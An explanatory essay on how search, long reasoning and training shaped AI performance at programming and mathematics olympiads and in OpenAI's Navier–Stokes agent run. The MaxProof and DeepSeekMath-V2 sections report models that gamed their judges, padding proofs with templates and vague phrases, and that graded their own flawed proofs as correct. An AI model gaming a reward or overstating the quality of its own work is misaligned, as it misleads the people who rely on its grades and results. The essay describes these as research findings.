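At that rating, o3 would have been among the top 200 active competitors in the world, but far behind the best, who solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered. The leaderboard beside the Codeforces discussion *So it's official O3 mini reached +2k and O3 2700 ELO ratings* showed the top player, who competes as tourist, at 3856. By the Elo formula, o3 would finish above tourist about once in 700 contests.

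### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

That gap closed within about eighteen months. At IOI 2025, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that the system combined several general-purpose reasoning models, none of which OpenAI had trained specially for the contest.

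In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best university team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the reasoning system chose its own submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its first answer was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have placed it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

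In July 2026, an OpenAI system won both divisions of an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI-sponsored event that brings 12 of the world's best competitive programmers to Tokyo. The system solved all five algorithm problems within seven hours, including two that no human finalist solved (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). It scored 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). An OpenAI researcher described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness to scale compute at test time. The system therefore still used some external search, and it took about three hours on one problem.

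Hand-built search still worked well for improving a weaker model's results. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used it to bring the open model gpt-oss-120b to a gold-medal score on the IOI 2025 problems. Their method, much like o1-ioi's, was to sample many programs, group them by behaviour and rank the groups.

The same group at NVIDIA went further in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), which describes a search called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that differ as much as possible from one another. In the next round, the system gives the model the subtask scores and three of the earlier programs. On the IOI 2025 problems, a model called Ultra-CC averaged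 304 points with a single program per problem and 502 after five rounds, with no change to its weights.

Ficek and colleagues then ran a modified version during IOI 2026, before the problems were public, and scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, as People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also reports. The run had the same time and submission limits as the students, but it was unofficial, the IOI did not supervise it, and it used up to 760 GPUs. Five later runs of the standard version scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so a win over Xu was likely but not certain.

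By late October 2026, the strongest models no longer needed even this much external search. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% on three years of IOI problems, including those from 2026, which came out after the models' training. Each ran in an ordinary coding agent that could write and test programs. The models had to decide when a solution was finished without ever seeing its official score, whereas a student can use 50 scored submissions per problem.

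### How one chain of thought can be a search

A long chain of thought can do within one text what the IOI systems did with thousands of separate programs. Suppose a problem asks for the fewest coins that make a given amount, with coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A model might first propose always taking the largest coin that fits. It tests the idea on small amounts and finds that 6 comes out as 4+1+1, although 3+3 uses only two coins. It drops the idea and instead computes the best answer for every amount in turn:

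$$b(n)=1+\min\{b(n-1),\,b(n-3),\,b(n-4)\}$$

with $b(0)=0$ and negative amounts left out. It then checks this method against a slow program that tries every combination.

The proposals come from the model's prior, the small cases and the slow program are used to evaluate them, and the length of the text is the search budget. OpenAI also trained o1 and o3 to run code while they reason, so part of the evaluation comes from executing the program, which is more reliable than the model's own judgment of it.

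There is no explicit tree as in AlphaGo's search. The text itself records what the model has tried, and this gives a long chain an advantage over independent samples. Say the model starts with the largest-coin rule 70% of the time, the correct method 20% of the time and some other wrong method 10% of the time. Two independent attempts include the correct method 36% of the time. If the model instead makes both attempts in one chain, always notices a failure and never repeats it, the figure is

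$$0.2+0.7\times\frac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\times\frac{0.2}{0.9}\approx 0.69$$

The advantage disappears if the model doesn't notice the failure.

### Why extra tokens add serial computation

Longer text also lets a model carry out calculations that it can't do in one pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each works on the output of the one before. A network with 100 layers therefore performs at most 100 stages of computation in sequence before it produces the next token, however many calculations each layer does in parallel. But every token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so after 1,000 tokens the final answer can depend on up to 100,000 stages in sequence.

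To work out where five cups end up after 1,000 swaps, a person would follow the swaps one at a time. A model that writes down the new order after each swap has only one easy step to do at a time, but if it must answer immediately, it has to combine all 1,000 swaps within its fixed number of layers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a formal version of this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). A transformer that answers in a single pass, with realistic limits on numerical precision, can solve only problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which circuits of fixed depth can handle. Tracking cups through arbitrarily long lists is outside that class unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), they showed that intermediate tokens remove the limit. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially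 with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of constant depth can use $T$ intermediate tokens to solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on serial tasks, including composing permutations (the general form of the cup problem), and found that chains of thought made the shallow ones much more accurate.

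These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. They also explain why a thousand short answers can't always replace one long one. Each short answer has only a few sequential stages, and voting among the answers doesn't combine those stages into a longer sequence. The extra tokens in a long answer give the model no new facts about the world, but hard contest problems rarely depend on missing facts.

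### "Without new training"

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used to answer in one graph, and with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning in the other. The graphs made inference-time compute famous, though later contest results have long since surpassed the accuracies they show. The second graph means that training had to change o1's weights before its long reasoning became so useful.

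In reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR), the model writes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that DeepSeek's published version rewarded only the final answer and its format. The model still learned to backtrack and correct itself without being directly rewarded for either, presumably because attempts that included these steps succeeded more often.

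The phrase "without new training" therefore applies to o3 only during the contest itself. The model learned to use a long chain of reasoning from training that reinforced what passed tests of correctness, rather than what imitated people. This makes o3 weaker evidence about what search can do with a prior learned from humans than the chess networks trained only on human games. It could still be good evidence if the training only brought out abilities the model had already learned by imitating human text, but researchers disagree about whether it did.

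### Does the training add abilities or select among them?

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that reinforcement learning selects for reasoning the base model can already produce. They gave mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems to models before and after this training, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

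A made-up case with two problems shows how that can happen. Before training, the model solves one problem 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to 0.01%:

| | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 52% |

The trained model is far better when a user wants one answer, but worse at generating candidates for a large search. AlphaGo's developers had earlier found the same trade-off. Their self-play policy was stronger than the one trained on human games, but it guided the search less well.

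There is a mechanical reason to expect such training to stay close to what the model can already do. In GRPO, a common training method, the model learns from a problem only if some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. With 16 attempts and a success rate of $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$$

which is about 15% when $p$ is 1%, one in 625 when $p$ is 0.01%, and zero when $p$ is zero.

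One reply to Yue and colleagues is that coverage overstates the base models' ability. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a mathematics attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, as judged by another language model. On that measure, the trained models kept their lead even with many attempts. This objection is serious for problems with short numerical answers, which a weak model can get right by luck. It applies much less to programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests and where Yue and colleagues also saw the base models catch up.

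A different reply is that most of the training runs had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some puzzles where the original model failed at every attempt, the trained model usually succeeded. That is hard to explain as selection among answers the model was already giving. The improvement was probably gradual, with success on easier puzzles making parts of the harder ones more likely, until groups of attempts at the harder ones began to include both successes and failures. But the gains were smallest where the original model was already strong, and on some mathematics benchmarks coverage did not grow at all. The starting model had also already learned from the long reasoning of a stronger model, so it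 had not learned only by imitating people.

The 2026 work by Ficek and colleagues allows a comparison at a more useful scale, with a model of 30 billion parameters called Nano. They trained it on 1.2 million solutions, with reasoning, by the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then with reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems. Its average scores on the IOI 2025 problems were:

| Nano | Score out of 600 |
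|---|---|
| Starting model, one program per problem | 130 |
| Starting model, best of 200 programs | 272 |
| After copying the stronger model, one program | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning as well, one program | 291 |
| After both, best of 200 programs | 461 |

Here the starting model does not catch up with the fully trained model. Its best result from 200 programs is below the trained model's score with one, and when both get 200 programs the gap is 189 points. But most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the starting model, its score rose only from 21.7% to 24.9% of the maximum in 30 steps, compared with 46.7% after copying. They suggest that it is hard to learn which steps mattered when a very long attempt gets a single reward at the end. Yue and colleagues had also found that copying a stronger model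 could extend the range of problems a model can solve, even where reinforcement learning did not.

These studies indicate that short runs of this training mostly make good answers more frequent, while long, varied runs can add abilities that the starting model did not show in any feasible number of attempts. The frontier companies' runs are surely closer to the second kind, but no one outside those companies has the coverage curves for o3 or GPT-6 Astra before and after training.

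### How much comes from thinking longer

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much of the gains from reasoning models came from training and how much from longer reasoning. On OpenAI's o1 graphs, about 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while about 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved accuracy about as much as a threefold increase in the length of reasoning ($\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$). By that rule, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

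Ord also looked at the original step from a base model to a reasoning model. Training notably improved results for reasoning chains of equal length, but in Ord's example most of the gain came from making the chains about 30 times longer. As with Jones's Hex programs, training uses compute once, while inference uses it every time the model runs. Ord expected reinforcement learning to become too expensive to expand much further, leaving inference as the main way to turn more compute into better results.

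The estimate is rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes. The gains from training and from longer reasoning also aren't fully separate, since, as Ord accepts, training made the longer chains productive. The share attributed to longer reasoning therefore isn't what the base model would have gained by writing 30 times as much.

In a January 2025 comment under *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern argued that each problem o1 solves can become training data for the next model. A developer can take a long session that finally reached the right answer, cut out the dead ends and train a successor on the short version. This challenges the accounting of costs, because the company pays for the search once and the successor starts from a better prior, as AlphaGo Zero did after each round of self-play. Gwern expected the gains from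 more search with the same model to level off quickly, and thought a better model would soon be the only way to keep improving.

Nano is a small example of this, although it learned from another model's solutions. After this training, it solved 70.7% of the problems on a separate contest benchmark with one attempt each, slightly more than the other model's 69.5%. It still scored lower on the IOI problems, with 46.7% to the other model's 55.3%.

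Vals AI's October 2026 scores also fit Gwern's expectation better than the idea that progress will come mainly from longer reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.2% on the IOI problems and used about 4.5 million tokens per test. The later GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.9% with about 970,000 tokens, roughly a fifth as many, at less than a sixth of the cost. The token counts include files and test results that the agent reads, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of the improvement came from training on earlier models' solutions.

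## Olympiad proofs: a model that searches and checks its own arguments

A programming contest comes with tests that a computer can run, but an ordinary written proof has no such tests. Developers can avoid this problem by having the system write in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker accepts only valid proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean when it contributed to a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Most mathematicians write their proofs in words, however, and a person or another language model has to evaluate those proofs.

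The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and a correct answer without a proof earns little.

### A loop around a fixed model

In July 2025, two researchers tried to get such proofs from publicly available models without training them. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, ran one model in a loop:

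1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves the draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call and nearly always used them all on the first draft, so this step gives it a second budget.
3. In a separate call, the model acts as a grader. It goes through the proof step by step and lists every problem as a critical error or a gap in the justification, without trying to fix it.
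4. An optional review removes complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof using the list, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a proof that passes five checks and gives up on one that keeps showing serious errors.

The whole procedure runs as many times as needed. It solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5.

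The grader works without a reference solution. Huang and Yang say that it rarely misses a critical error and that running it again usually catches any it missed, but they did not measure its error rate. Suppose, for example, that one draft in ten is correct, and that each check passes a correct proof 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Then 25% of the proofs that pass one check are correct, compared with 96% of those that pass five independent checks.

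But the same model wrote the proof, so its grading mistakes may not be independent. If one wrong proof in ten contains an error that the model never detects, only 39% of the proofs that pass all five checks are correct. More checks wouldn't help, because they would reject some correct proofs and none of the wrong proofs whose errors it can't detect.

All three models failed on Problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid while leaving one square uncovered in every row and column. Gemini tried to prove that 4,048 tiles were necessary, although far fewer are enough. Its argument relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares.

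### How much the loop added

MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, had given the same models the same problems without the loop. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose one for human grading. Gemini scored 31.6% of the points, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang put their own result at 85.7% for all three. (That is 36 points, although five complete solutions are worth 35.)

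The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison is inexact. Huang and Yang did not control for the amount of computation, and their evidence is the full proofs they published rather than marks from MathArena's graders.

The better test was the IMC 2025, a university contest held after the code's release. MathArena ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored it at 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have ranked 92nd. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's account of its methods, includes the instructions given to the model for this contest, which state that human judges will grade its proof.

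The first version of the IMO result was open to an obvious objection because Huang and Yang had given the model hints. They suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Both are standard techniques, but knowing which one suits a problem can be a good part of solving it. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and got solutions to both problems using more computation. This shows that the model can solve the problems without hints, but not how reliably it does so. Google's IMO system also received general hints and a collection of past solutions, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a roundup of reactions to the results.

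Contamination is another worry, since a model may have seen the solutions in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest, and Huang and Yang disabled web search, but GPT-5 came out afterwards. Huang and Yang reply that any contamination would also have helped GPT-5 in MathArena's test. This is only partly convincing, because GPT-5 might produce a partly memorized solution only after several revisions. The results for the two older models and the IMC test are therefore better evidence.

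The loop seems to have brought out an ability the models already had. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* similarly argued of Google's IMO system that public models already had much of what was needed. But these were reasoning models, so their ability did not come only from imitating people.

### Training a model to find errors

Later systems trained the checker as well. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a model write proofs for 17,503 contest problems and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a proof with minor gaps and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The checker's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

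A checker could still earn that reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 but inventing the reasons, and invented errors are useless for revising a proof. So Shao and colleagues trained another model to judge whether the reported errors were real, and included its verdict in the checker's reward. That model's average rating of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores the checker gave to proofs were no less accurate.

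The checker then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. When the researchers asked this model to write and grade a proof in one answer, it tended to call its proof correct even where the separate checker easily found flaws. They therefore also rewarded honest grading:

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{review}}$$

A correct proof with an accurate review earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes what is wrong with it, and 0 if the model gives it full marks.

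As the proofs got better, their errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human scores with automatic ones. The system checked each proof many times, then ran further checks to confirm any errors reported. It labeled a proof correct if no check found a real error. These labels agreed well with experts in spot checks, but a proof with an error that none of the models could detect would have entered the training data labeled as correct.

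For the hardest problems, the trained model kept a pool of 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It ran for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks. In each round, it wrote eight revisions of every proof in the pool, each based on a different critique. Human experts then graded the best proof. The system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest on which the best human scored 90. Both contests predate the model's release, so its training data may have included the problems or their solutions. Shao and colleagues also don't report its scores on these contests without the search, so it's unclear how much the search added to what the model learned in training.

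### MaxProof

MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, did report scores with and without search. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's M3 model learned to write, check and repair proofs, and how a search then used all three skills.

Before this training, MiniMax had rewarded an earlier model with the scores of a single judge, and that model learned to score well instead of proving things. Its proofs became about three times as long, more than 80% followed the same template, and phrases such as "it can be shown" replaced the hard steps. The researchers gave 30 proofs that had received full marks to a second judge, along with the same reference solutions. It rated 17% correct, 50% partly correct and 33% wrong.

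Even these figures are uncertain, because the second judge makes serious mistakes in two of the four cases that Chen and colleagues print. In one, it gives $9=(5^2-1)/(2^2-1)$ as a counterexample, but the right-hand side is 8. In the other, a problem from IMO 2010 about moving coins between boxes, it calls the correct answer wrong, claiming that a certain weighted total never changes modulo 2011, but the first legal move changes that total from 63 to 66. Both proofs had large gaps and didn't deserve full marks, but some of the judge's reasons for rejecting them were wrong.

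When training M3, MiniMax removed the standard phrases and headings from its proofs before three judges graded them, two using a marking scheme. The lowest score became the reward. This rejects more good proofs, but each wrong rejection loses only one example, whereas accepting a flawed proof teaches the model to repeat the error. M3 learned to check proofs by reproducing the judges' lists of errors, and to repair them from corrections that the judges had fully accepted. MiniMax merged these skills into a single set of weights.

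During a contest problem, the weights stay fixed and the search proceeds as follows:

1. M3 writes 32 proofs and checks each one four times. The lowest of the four scores counts.
2. It picks up to four promising proofs that differ from one another and revises each in two ways. One revision fixes the listed errors, and the other tries a different route.
3. It checks the new proofs, adds them to the pool and repeats step 2 for up to ten rounds. It stops early if two proofs have full marks.
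4. The four best proofs enter a tournament. M3 compares them in pairs, with three votes per pair, and submits the winner.

The search therefore produces at most 112 proofs per problem. Adding up the best scores Chen and colleagues list for each problem shows where the points came from:

| M3 | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 27 | 26 |
| Best of the first 32 proofs | 24 | 36 |
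| Best after one round of revision | 32 | 36 |
| Best after ten rounds | 35 | 40 |
| Proof chosen by the tournament | 35 | 36 |

The USAMO is the United States' national olympiad, also marked out of 42. On the IMO problems, most of the improvement came from revision. None of the first 32 proofs of Problem 1 scored more than 1 point, but one round of revision raised the best score to 5 and four rounds raised it to 7. Picking the best of the original proofs would have earned at most 1 point. Revision lets a model build on partial progress, somewhat as a game program extends a promising line.

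On the USAMO, by contrast, the best proofs of each problem among the first 32 already totaled 36 points, the same as the final score. Chen and colleagues say that simple sampling would have gained far less than 10 points, but they did not test this, and judging by their own table, sampling and selection could account for the whole gain. In their notes, they credit revision with the full marks on Problem 6, but the table shows that an initial proof already had full marks. Revision did improve the best proof of Problem 2 from 2 points to 6, but the tournament selected a 2-point proof for submission, apparently because M3 favored its style.

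Oddly, the best of 32 proofs scored lower than a single attempt in the IMO column. The checks inside the search may have been stricter than the grading of the single attempts, so the first two rows can only be compared roughly.

Chen and colleagues don't report how often M3's own checker accepts a wrong proof. Experts reviewed the submitted proofs and found that all nine with full marks were correct. That is encouraging, but nine proofs are too few to rule out an error rate above a quarter. It is also unclear whether the checker was given reference solutions. The published prompt has a space for one, but in the description of the search, the checker receives only the problem and the proof. If M3 had the reference solutions during these contests, the results would be weak evidence that it can check new mathematics.

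Training can also teach a checker the wrong thing in less obvious ways. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved a checker's results on proofs but not its precision on problems with a known final answer. They concluded that current models often reward style or procedure instead of valid mathematics.

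### The scores beside the students'

At IMO 2025, a gold medal required 35 points. About a tenth of the contestants won gold (67 of 630; Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025), and five had full marks (Dawn, 2025). MaxProof scored 35, just enough for gold. Google's Gemini Deep Think also scored 35, and IMO coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students' (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, but without official grading. These systems were far better than almost anyone at school mathematics, but still behind the best students.

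A year later, AI models had caught up. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists 666 contestants at the Shanghai contest and a gold threshold of 29. At least six students had full marks, three of them from China, and a score of 38 ranked 12th in the official IMO results. The Chinese company RedNote announced the first perfect score by an AI model, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to البلاد's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتفوق في أولمبياد الرياضيات الدولي لأول مرة* (2026).

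Public models did as well. Cline, which makes a coding agent, tested several of them on the 2026 problems and published their best scores in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*:

| | Score out of 42 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| Gold-medal threshold | 29 | |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |
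| Median contestant | 16 | |

These are best scores, so a typical run may do worse. But a 12-cent result above the gold threshold suggests that better models now do much of what an elaborate loop did in 2025. Chen and colleagues had already conceded that the strongest models from other companies could write concise solutions to the more routine problems in a single attempt, while M3 needed many rounds and long case-by-case arguments.

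An AI system that gets full marks has matched the best students, but the contest can't show whether it is better than they are. The contestants also aren't the best living mathematicians, who work on unsolved problems and may spend years on one.

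## The Navier–Stokes run and other very large inference budgets

In early September 2026, OpenAI assigned about 10,000 AI agents to an unsolved problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are used by engineers to design aircraft. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

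OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the agents' proof that a flow can break down. In their solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex forms, then shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. The agents had the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it.

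Nobody had published such a proof, so the system passed human level in the sense that it produced something new. It is much harder to tell how much search contributed.

### How the agents shared the work

An agent here is a copy of the model that works on a task over many steps and can use tools. These agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, and the members of a group could send each other messages. The work then went roughly as follows:

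1. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.
2. It also gave agents some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by finding a breakdown that needs no outside force.
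3. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts.

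The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. That is as much text as a million answers of the maximum length Yang and colleagues allowed in their tests of cheaper models. But the agents built on each other's results, so the limit on what independent samples can achieve doesn't apply to the run as a whole.

Agents that share results can be far more likely to succeed than agents working alone. Suppose a proof needs three intermediate results in a row, and an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding each. If 10,000 agents work alone, the chance that any of them finds all three is about one in 100,000. If they share every result, about ten find the first one, all the agents continue from there, and the group almost certainly gets all three.

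This works only if someone can recognise a useful intermediate result. Lean checked the finished proof exactly, but OpenAI describes that as a separate stage after the agents had found their solution. Its announcement doesn't explain how the agents, or Codex, judged which unfinished ideas were worth pursuing.

### What people and earlier training supplied

Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the agents as working largely autonomously, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. Both descriptions fit OpenAI's account. The agents found the argument, but people chose the problems and wrote the variants. People also noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising and reassigned the agents, so they were part of the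 evaluator at the highest level of the search.

People also supplied the mathematics that the agents started from. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out a possible approach over the last few years. The agents had a copy of the internet, so they could presumably read the two mathematicians' papers.

OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. It had been training the model only since 28 August, and it cites a "step change" in the model's performance as one reason for making the attempt. It reported no run with fewer agents or an older model, so outsiders cannot separate the contribution of the search from that of the training.

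A dispute over credit makes it even harder to tell how much of the result came from search. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for almost a year, and that Buckmaster says they had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If ideas from those drafts had reached the model's weights, part of what looks like a result of search would have come from training.

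OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is more than the prize, which the company doesn't intend to claim.

### One model, two scaffolds

OpenAI also reported no run with a different scaffold, the program that organises a model's calls, tools and parallel copies. The test ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the effect of a scaffold can be. It puts a model into interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal, so the model has to explore and remember what it has learned. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, has a standard scaffold that it uses for different companies' models. OpenAI's models have also taken the test with a scaffold adapted to them:

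| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). For the newer model, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the perfect score, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes both of ARC Prize's figures.

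With the standard scaffold, the newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the older one. Changing the scaffold added 29.7 points for the newer model and 37.2 for the older one. Constantin's title still goes too far in crediting the harness (scaffold) instead of the model, since GPT-6 Astra solved most of the test without the adapted scaffold.

The gain may not come from more computation either. A scaffold also determines what a model can remember from earlier steps, and even the standard one lets it carry forward notes it selects. People could solve all the puzzles when the test came out in March 2026, so a perfect score can't show that a model has passed the human level.

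### Computation beyond the training budget

A reasoning model practises with limited token budgets during reinforcement learning. If it never used more than 100,000 tokens on a problem in training, a million may not help it afterwards. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes inference compute that helps only up to the amounts used in training from compute that keeps helping beyond them. Tillman calls the second kind compute extrapolation.

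A single enormous training task shouldn't count as the limit, because a model learns little from one task. Tillman therefore sets the limit $N$ so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that each use at most $N$. The ceiling of compute extrapolation is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gain beyond $N$ with what the earlier trend predicts. If $f$ is a curve fitted to the results up to $N$, and the model's measured performance with a larger budget $C$ is $m(C)$, the slope at $C$ is

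$$p=\frac{m(C)-f(N)}{f(C)-f(N)}$$

Suppose $N$ is 100,000 tokens, accuracy there is 40%, and the trend adds 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The trend predicts 50% at a million tokens. If the model reaches 45%, its slope is 0.5. If the model keeps improving at half the trend's rate up to two million tokens and then stops, its final accuracy is about 46.5% and its ceiling is 20. At ten million tokens the trend predicts 60%, so the slope has dropped to about 0.33.

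Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had almost no compute extrapolation, and that companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. The evidence on early models comes mostly from open ones, whose training budgets are public. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models on a mathematics contest with up to 32,000 tokens, about one and a half to two times their training budgets. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought almost no gain.

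Setlur and colleagues traced the difference to whether a model can check answers better than it can find them. They trained a small model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Checking a proposed equation is easy, and the model kept improving at 8 to 16 times its training budget. The model was poor at checking multiplication of long numbers, and 16 times the budget improved its accuracy on that task by at most 2%. After the researchers taught it to check its multiplications, extra tokens helped much more.

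*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons why reasoning may stall at the training budget. Training rewards only answers that finish within the budget, so models learn to stop early. If they do continue, they are working from longer texts than they trained on, and they tend to repeat themselves. Earlier attempts to fix this usually stopped helping at three or four times the training budget.

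Wu and colleagues had their model reason for a while, write a summary of a paragraph or two, discard the rest and continue from the summary. This keeps each stretch of reasoning within a length the model was trained to handle, however long the whole process takes. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on a budget of 16,000 tokens. On problems from a Harvard–MIT contest, its accuracy rose from 40% at that budget to nearly 70% at about 512,000 tokens, 32 times as many. That is far beyond the training budget, but the model had also practised continuing from stored summaries during training, so it had some experience of later stages.

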